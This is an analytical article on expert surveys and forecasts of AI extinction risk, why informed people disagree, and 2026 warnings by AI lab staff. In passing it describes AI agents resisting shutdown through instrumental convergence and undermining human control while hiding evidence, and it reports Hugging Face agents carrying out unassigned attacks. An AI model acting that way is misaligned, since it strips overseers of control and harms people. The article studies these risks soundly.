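| ESPAI, December 2024 | 1,580 authors at six venues | 10% | Same | Median 10%, mean 18.3%; HLMI 2042 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts and superforecasters | — | Year most panellists agree that AGI exists, if before 2100 | Experts 2050; superforecasters 2047 |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | — | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%; AGI 2033 |
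| University College London, published 2025 | Over 4,000 AI researchers | 4% | Main concern about AI, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over 270 experts | — | Chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | — | When AGI will arrive | 22.3% said it already exists |

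### Whether worried researchers answer more often

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that ESPAI's results are skewed towards alarm. Non-response bias could cause this if the researchers who answered were more worried than those who didn't. In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If all of them thought the risk was zero, the median for everyone contacted would also be zero. The size of any bias therefore depends on who declined and why.

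Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has replied to this and other criticisms. In *FAQ*, she cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and would predict about 10% for a mailing list as long as hers. Her survey's 15% is respectable by that standard, but a normal response rate doesn't rule out bias.

Her better evidence is that people knew little about the survey's content when they decided whether to answer. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction first appears on the third page, so few can have left because of it. Of those who started answering, 95% finished. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, the true median would be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported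 median.

AI Impacts also checked whether people with a strong interest in AI risk had pushed the figure up. Only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Grace found that the median was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or very little thought. For most of them, it had come up in no more than a few conversations.

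That makes it very unlikely that researchers already deeply worried about AI produced the headline figure. It is harder to rule out an effect from researchers who find the subject silly and don't respond. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them cited the effects they expected such research to have, including more support for slowing AI and less attention to "systemic problems". Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show whether non-response skewed the figure.

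The responses also show signs of bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded 84% as often as average, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier and rated extinction or disempowerment more likely. Women responded about two-thirds as often as average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted.

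A bigger gap may be researchers at the leading companies, who build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents them because their companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. A survey that mostly reaches academics could therefore give later dates than one that reached both groups.

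Critics have also suggested that AI Impacts might want results that please its funders. Grace replies that the work has been easy to fund, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents, which reduces bias. The published question wording is a better safeguard than her assurance, because anyone can check it for slant.

The University College London survey has larger problems of the same kind. Grace notes that its response rate was 4%, that the researchers did not explain how they chose whom to contact, and that they apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. Anyone who dismisses ESPAI because of non-response has even more reason to discount this survey's 3% figure.

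Comparisons between questions are more reliable than single figures. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, argues that non-response distorts findings such as which tasks researchers expect AI to master first less than it distorts single figures. Comparisons between years are reliable only if similar people respond each time. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so part of the rise in the median could come from a change in who responded.

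### How much the wording matters

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes respondents' forecasts more than eight years of AI progress have. In 2024, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all tasks, known as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. That gap of 56 years is down from about 70 in 2023, but the HLMI date has moved by only 19 years since 2016.

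Since jobs are made up of tasks, anyone who gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 should give the automation of every occupation at least a 50% chance by the same year.

Differences in definitions and wording may explain part of the gap, Portfolio reports. "Every task" is abstract, so respondents may picture tasks AI already does well, while "every occupation" may make them think of a particular job, such as nurse or priest, that they can't imagine a machine doing. Mowshowitz stresses that HLMI is a very high bar because it includes physical work. If respondents read the definition less strictly, 2042 is too early a date for what it literally describes.

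LEAP fits this pattern. Its experts gave a later date for AGI than ESPAI's respondents gave for HLMI, even though LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to reach. LEAP also asked about occupations. The panels and the years differ as well, so wording is only one possible reason for the later date.

The trend toward earlier dates is more trustworthy than the 2042 date itself, because the date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2116 in 2023 to 2098 in 2024. Planning around 2042 as "the experts' date" would be a mistake.

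The extinction questions have a similar flaw. In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the version about humans' inability to control AI and 5% for the general version. But loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, and people tend to give round numbers, which can turn a small difference into a doubling. Still, a researcher who says 5% could probably have said 10% if the question had been worded slightly differently.

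More worryingly, people may say 5% when they mean something tiny. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A change of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

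Grace doubts that this explains ESPAI's results. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many respondents also gave much more than 5%, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. This is a good reply to the idea that people merely round up, but it is weaker against the idea that many respondents have no number in mind and say 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely but serious". If so, the lightning version would just suggest a different number.

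Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% or 10% is for literal extinction, because the question covers both extinction and disempowerment. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and she thinks the share for extinction may be low. The survey therefore doesn't support a headline that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

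Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on the world. Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly wrong, even if their average is accurate. She gives two reasons for surveying them anyway. The surveys have disproved the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they used the guesses of many informed people than those of whoever happens to be in the room.

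The superforecasters in LEAP provide a partial check on the experts' forecasts, because their accuracy has been tested on other questions. Their conditional date for AGI was only three years earlier than the experts' date, so the experts' date does not seem to result from a lack of forecasting skill. The two groups may still disagree about survival, since superforecasters in the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave extinction by AI a much lower probability than specialists did. Accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2047.

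Some of ESPAI's shorter-term forecasts are now close enough to check. In 2023 respondents expected that within five years AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, or produce a new song that sounds like a particular pop star. Coding agents and music generators can already do something close to both, so those forecasts were not too early. By later respondents' estimates, the HLMI forecasts have so far been too late, because every round has given an earlier date than the one before. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now. But most of the change came in a single jump around the arrival of ChatGPT, and one surprise isn't enough to show that researchers always react too late.

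Sceptics instead attribute the early dates to an old habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites 2014 research which found that people have long tended to predict AGI in roughly 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they make the prediction. The move to 2042 might be a return to that habit, but the review leaves the question open.

ESPAI's history doesn't fit well with a habit of always saying "about 20 years". Its forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, whereas that habit would have made it one year later every year. The first two rounds put HLMI 45 and 37 years away, far outside the usual range, and only the last two, at 24 and 18 years, fall within it. The next few rounds will be a better test. If respondents in 2030 still say that HLMI is 18 years away, the date will have slipped to 2048, as the sceptics would expect.

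## Why informed people disagree about survival

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, puts it below 1%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites both men to show how far apart specialists are. To see where they part ways, it helps to lay out the case for high risk as four premises:

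1. Someone will soon build AI far more capable than humans.
2. Its goals may not match ours.
3. It could defeat attempts to correct it.
4. Competition will keep its makers from being cautious enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold all four premises in a very strong form. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Bengio takes all four premises seriously but thinks people can still avoid that outcome. Most sceptics accept at least one premise and reject another.

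### Where sceptics reject the argument

Informed people disagree about whether far more capable AI will arrive soon. Bengio has given a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). LeCun denies that today's methods lead there. He thinks that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, understand too little of the physical world and plan too badly, and that making them bigger won't fix this. Only 27% of the AI experts in Field's survey agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. But these doubts are about current methods, so if a laboratory found what those methods lack in 2030, AI could still overtake humans soon afterwards.

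Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They think AI will change the world slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it, and hospitals and banks will likewise need years to learn where they can trust AI. That would leave time to notice and fix problems. The comparison works less well for AI companies, which can use a new model for AI research almost at once; Anthropic's new waiting period before doing so is only 14 days.

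**Goals that don't match ours.** Engineers train an AI by adjusting a huge network until its behaviour scores well, not by writing its goals directly, and different goals can produce the same score. A model rewarded for answers that people like might end up aiming at truth or at approval. It would look the same either way until it had a chance to mislead people without getting caught. Yudkowsky and Soares think so few of the possible goals would allow humans to survive that present methods would almost certainly fail to produce one.

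LeCun treats this as an engineering problem and proposes systems that can act only in ways that satisfy objectives and safety limits chosen by their designers. Other sceptics doubt that AI will have goals of its own, and 37% of Field's respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without such goals. That became harder to believe once companies began selling agents that pursue a task for hours, although a goal set by a customer is different from one the AI has on its own. Bengio is worried enough that in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.

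**Resisting correction.** An AI might resist correction even if its goal sounds harmless. **Instrumental convergence** is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Suppose one AI is trying to cure malaria and another is trying to make money on the stock market. Both will do better with more computers and cash. Both will also fail if someone switches them off, so they have a reason to prevent that even if they don't hate people or fear death.

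The most direct reply is that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 35% of Field's respondents agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful argument that distinguishes what an AI can do from the power people give it. They say companies can limit an AI's access and monitor it, much as they already protect themselves against hackers and dishonest employees. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how badly a leading company can handle these controls, but people regained control, so it is evidence of poor monitoring and not of an AI that nobody can stop.

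**Competition.** Yudkowsky and Soares expect no company to hold back while its rivals continue, so they want an international agreement to halt the work. Amodei has called a six-week delay very substantial, which suggests how little time a leading company thinks it can spare. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that markets and regulators often punish carelessness. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its permits in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Its owner later shut down the robotaxi service, while Cruise's rival Waymo expanded. That worked because everyone could see the accident, but regulators would get no such warning from a model that behaved well until it could take control.

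### Four months of paid argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether people who disagree about such risks could persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) went through four stages of forecasting and discussion on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

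The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, experts and superforecasters were further apart on AI than on any other risk, and closest on nuclear war. The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. Their highest estimate of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate, mostly because some gave extremely small numbers.

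Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

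Some participants blamed the format. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted calls because he doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects in comment threads.

The institute's next study dealt with many of these complaints. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 "concerned" specialists and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, read background material, argued online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

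The two groups still hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Events, rather than the sceptics' arguments, had made them a little more hopeful about the caution premise.

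This stubbornness may not be unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### What they disagreed about

The 2023 study defined existential catastrophe unusually narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy to a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. A comfortable life under permanent AI control would not count. One reader objected that he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, though he otherwise mostly agreed with the concerned group.

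The definition explains only a little of the gap. When the institute asked about the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median answer was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

The most important disagreements roughly match the four premises. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

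Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that should have an answer by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even that question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The figure is small partly because an expected change also counts the chance that people get the answer they already expected. For example, one answer to a question strong enough to interest a concerned participant might lower her estimate from 25% to 6.2%, but if she gives that answer only a 20% chance, her estimate will probably rise to 29.7% instead.

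The two sides also looked for different evidence. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI's goals would turn out. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments and looked for evidence of AI seeking power in practice or of lethal new technologies. The events at Hugging Face are closer to that kind of evidence than another theoretical argument would be. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy would not have changed either side's mind much about survival. Someone who finds each new model frightening may therefore be reacting to news that both sides would give little weight.

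These disagreements rested on different ideas of what is normal. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Even so, many sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Whether timelines or danger explain the gap

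Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of the disagreement about survival. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170.

If we assume that only AI this powerful could cause the catastrophe, we can divide each group's total by its chance that such AI exists:

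Concerned: 20% ÷ 88% ≈ 23%

Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.13%

These figures are rough because the medians may come from different people, but nearly all of the gap comes from how dangerous each group thinks powerful AI would be once it exists. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's forecast of when it arrives, their total risk estimate would still be about 0.12%.

Two people can differ this much without either being certain. Suppose both give powerful AI about a 90% chance. A concerned person who gives each of the other three premises a 61% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets an overall estimate of about 20%. A sceptic who gives each of them 11% gets 0.12%. They differ by a factor of only five or six on each premise, but multiplying the three differences makes one overall estimate about 170 times the other.

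The institute asked both groups when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected very capable AI this century but thought it would take centuries more to control world events. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many odd tasks would still require people.

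The two groups nearly agree about the risk from AI over the next thousand years. The median estimate of the chance of at least one very bad outcome was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. The estimates are close partly because the list of outcomes was longer and included a halving of the population and very low human well-being. But some people who consider extinction by 2100 very unlikely also see a substantial risk of serious harm later.

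Disagreement about when AGI will arrive matters more for estimates of risk over the next few years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If two people agree on how dangerous AGI would be but differ this much on whether it will exist by 2030, their estimates of catastrophe by then will differ by about the same factor.

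People who expect advanced AI soon don't necessarily fear the AI itself. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect superintelligence within years but assume that its makers will control it. They worry that whoever builds it first will be able to overpower everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and mainly wants the United States and its allies to reach it before China.

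### Ignorance or self-selection

Worried experts often suspect that calm ones haven't studied the arguments, and Field's survey gives this some support. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses, which formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch AI off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those who saw AI as a tool were less familiar with AI safety research and wanted AGI sooner.

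Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both.

In Field's survey, 21% of these experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little. These results don't support the wording of Field's best-known finding, that only 21% had heard of the idea. Experts who were more familiar with such ideas tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

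This could mean that learning about the risk makes people worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. About 9% of respondents worked on AI safety, and most of them came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. In a sample this small, a few people who are both very worried and very well read can produce much of a correlation. Even so, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think catastrophic risks are overstated. Respondents may also have known the idea without the name, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

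Field tried to test the effect of knowledge directly by giving each person one of four short passages at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a much weaker test than the 2023 study, in which the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the sceptics still barely changed their views. However, the institute had picked those sceptics because they still gave extinction by AI less than a 1% chance in the earlier tournament, so the selection had probably already excluded people who were easily persuaded by the arguments.

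In ESPAI, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else, which is also hard to explain if the disagreement comes from ignorance. Ignorance may explain why some engineers dismiss the off-switch problem so quickly, but it doesn't explain the gap between the groups who argued for weeks.

Self-selection also explains some of the high estimates. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A reader of the results pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so the groups may differ partly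 in how dangerous they think the world is in general.

Estimates differ by employer even among people who know the arguments well. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, five said they worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their median estimate of the chance that AI with the wrong goals would ruin most of the future's value was 70%, compared with 26% among respondents who named other employers.

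People who think AI threatens human survival are more likely to study that risk. They may be right, but because the researchers who study it are not a random sample of experts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Scoring the short-range forecasts

A record of accurate forecasts could help us decide which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that and three other tests of AI, experts had given the outcomes that occurred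 an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. The experts may have expected technology in general to move faster, which would explain both results. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change.

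The experts' better record on AI is a good reason to take their shorter timelines seriously. It is a much weaker reason to adopt their estimates of extinction, because forecasters' accuracy on these questions in the tournament had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

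## Public warnings by people who build AI

In September 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to state their fears under their own names, unlike most survey respondents. The first person to do so reached a very large audience.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views.

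Other researchers had resigned over safety but drawn far less attention. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the year's events, including the break-in at Hugging Face, had made people outside the industry much more willing to listen.

### What exactly they claimed

Coxon's best-known sentence is about his colleagues' belief that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030, and it includes no probability. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both say this. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* collects his later interviews. He told CNN that today's models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart us. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and he thinks things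 could be out of control by the end of 2027.

He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore about the race itself and the corners he expects companies to cut as the pressure grows.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathers similar posts from other staff. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

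Christiano (2026) made a more detailed argument in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute. He thinks AI could take over all AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and within six months they could make more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Companies also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. If companies build superintelligence before they have much better ways to align it, he expects humans to lose control permanently, and then "most people could die".

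He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Those figures imply that the yearly risk rises, averaging about 5.9% in the second and third years. He said the numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

By mid-November, Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover in the next year had more than doubled. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If the industry does not slow down, he put the risk at significantly more than 10% and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Together, these estimates imply a more than 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives, assuming that only superintelligence could take over that soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports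 that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's study of Anthropic. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

In late September the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). The Czech technology site Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss.

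| Speaker | Event | Period | Estimate | Date of statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% | September 2026 | Zeteo |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | September 2026 | Christiano |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% | November 2026 | Patel |
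| Neel Nanda | Extinction | Not given | At least 10% | September 2026 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | Not given | About 50% | September 2026 | Smartmania |
| Geoffrey Hinton | p(doom), event not defined | Not given | 10–20% | August 2026 | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | Not given | 10% is "reasonable" | September 2026 | Zeteo |
| Yann LeCun | p(doom), event not defined | Not given | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | April 2026 | Scribner |
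| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Not given | Near certain, no number | 2025 | His book with Soares |

The date for LeCun comes from the ID number of his post on X. Scribner also lists estimates of about 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, but gives no dates for them, so neither has a row in the table. Yoshua Bengio has no row either, because the 2023 statement on extinction that he signed gives no probability.

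Only Hubinger and Christiano name a period. Their figures are not directly comparable, because Christiano's includes futures in which people survive but are not in control, and Hubinger's does not. Hubinger's figure works out at a little over 1% a year, about a quarter of Christiano's 4% for a single year. Irving's even odds could apply to the next ten years or to the rest of history.

### The calls to slow down

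In July, before Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 research staff at the companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*, the letter asked Washington to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The L.A. Times describes it as a call for a global slowdown, which is a stronger demand, because someone can want the means to slow development without wanting to slow it yet.

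Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that the Hugging Face agents had carried out attacks nobody had assigned them. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a much smaller disaster than the one Hubinger had described four days earlier.

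He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

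Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Altman committed to the first step, and Musk did not commit to any particular policy.

President Trump, by contrast, has applied political pressure to keep American technology ahead of China's, according to the Jerusalem Post's report. Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* reports that his administration is also trying to override state AI rules because it thinks caution could make the US lose the race.

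### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that a company that calls its product dangerous is boasting about its power. According to the L.A. Times, cynics also say the biggest companies want regulation because it would make it harder for new companies to compete. The timing encourages suspicion, since Anthropic has confidentially filed draft paperwork for selling shares to the public.

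If the warnings were marketing, most would come from people who gain when an AI company's value rises. The warnings would have started after the companies had something to sell, and the people giving them would recommend policies that hurt their rivals more than themselves.

Coxon does not fit the first prediction. He gave up his equity by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees' shares only start to vest after six. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Palisade's interviewees, left OpenAI in 2024 and now warns that nobody would control a superintelligence. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June and publicly agreed with Coxon, but his case is less clear because Down To Earth links his departure to the company's position on "killer drones". Statements from people who stayed are weaker evidence because they gave up nothing by making them. For example, Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote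 that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

The evidence against the second prediction is clearer. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, Amodei and Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety together (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Nick Bostrom had published his book on the danger two years earlier. The companies didn't invent this fear to sell chatbots, although they could still be making use of it. Academics with nothing to sell also reported it in ESPAI.

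Some of the proposed policies would hurt leading AI companies, and others would help them. Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly a year. That would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than almost anyone else. Amodei's evaluators would burden his own company too. But he also supports limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and measures against competitors who copy a leading model by training on its answers. Both would protect Anthropic's lead, though supporting them doesn't mean his concern about AI is insincere.

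Anthropic also plans to warn investors in its share sale that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Reuters reported. The warning proves little, since companies list remote dangers in share sale documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

On balance, the charge that these warnings are marketing is weak against the researchers and harder to dismiss for the executives. But sincere warnings can still be wrong. According to Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer doubted that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion after "six weeks on the job". Bremmer understated Coxon's experience, but three years of training models did not make him an expert on how civilisations end. Security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that the incidents so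 far call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

### Reasons to understate the danger

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should certainly distrust her, because the company pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls this the most honest answer to the question of whether such warnings are marketing. A salary can bias people in either direction, though, since staff who want to keep their jobs or have influence at work have a reason to sound calmer than they are.

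Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* quotes Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers phrase things to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. If both are right, public statements by these companies' leaders are milder than what they believe. But both men were describing their impressions, and nobody has compared private estimates with public ones.

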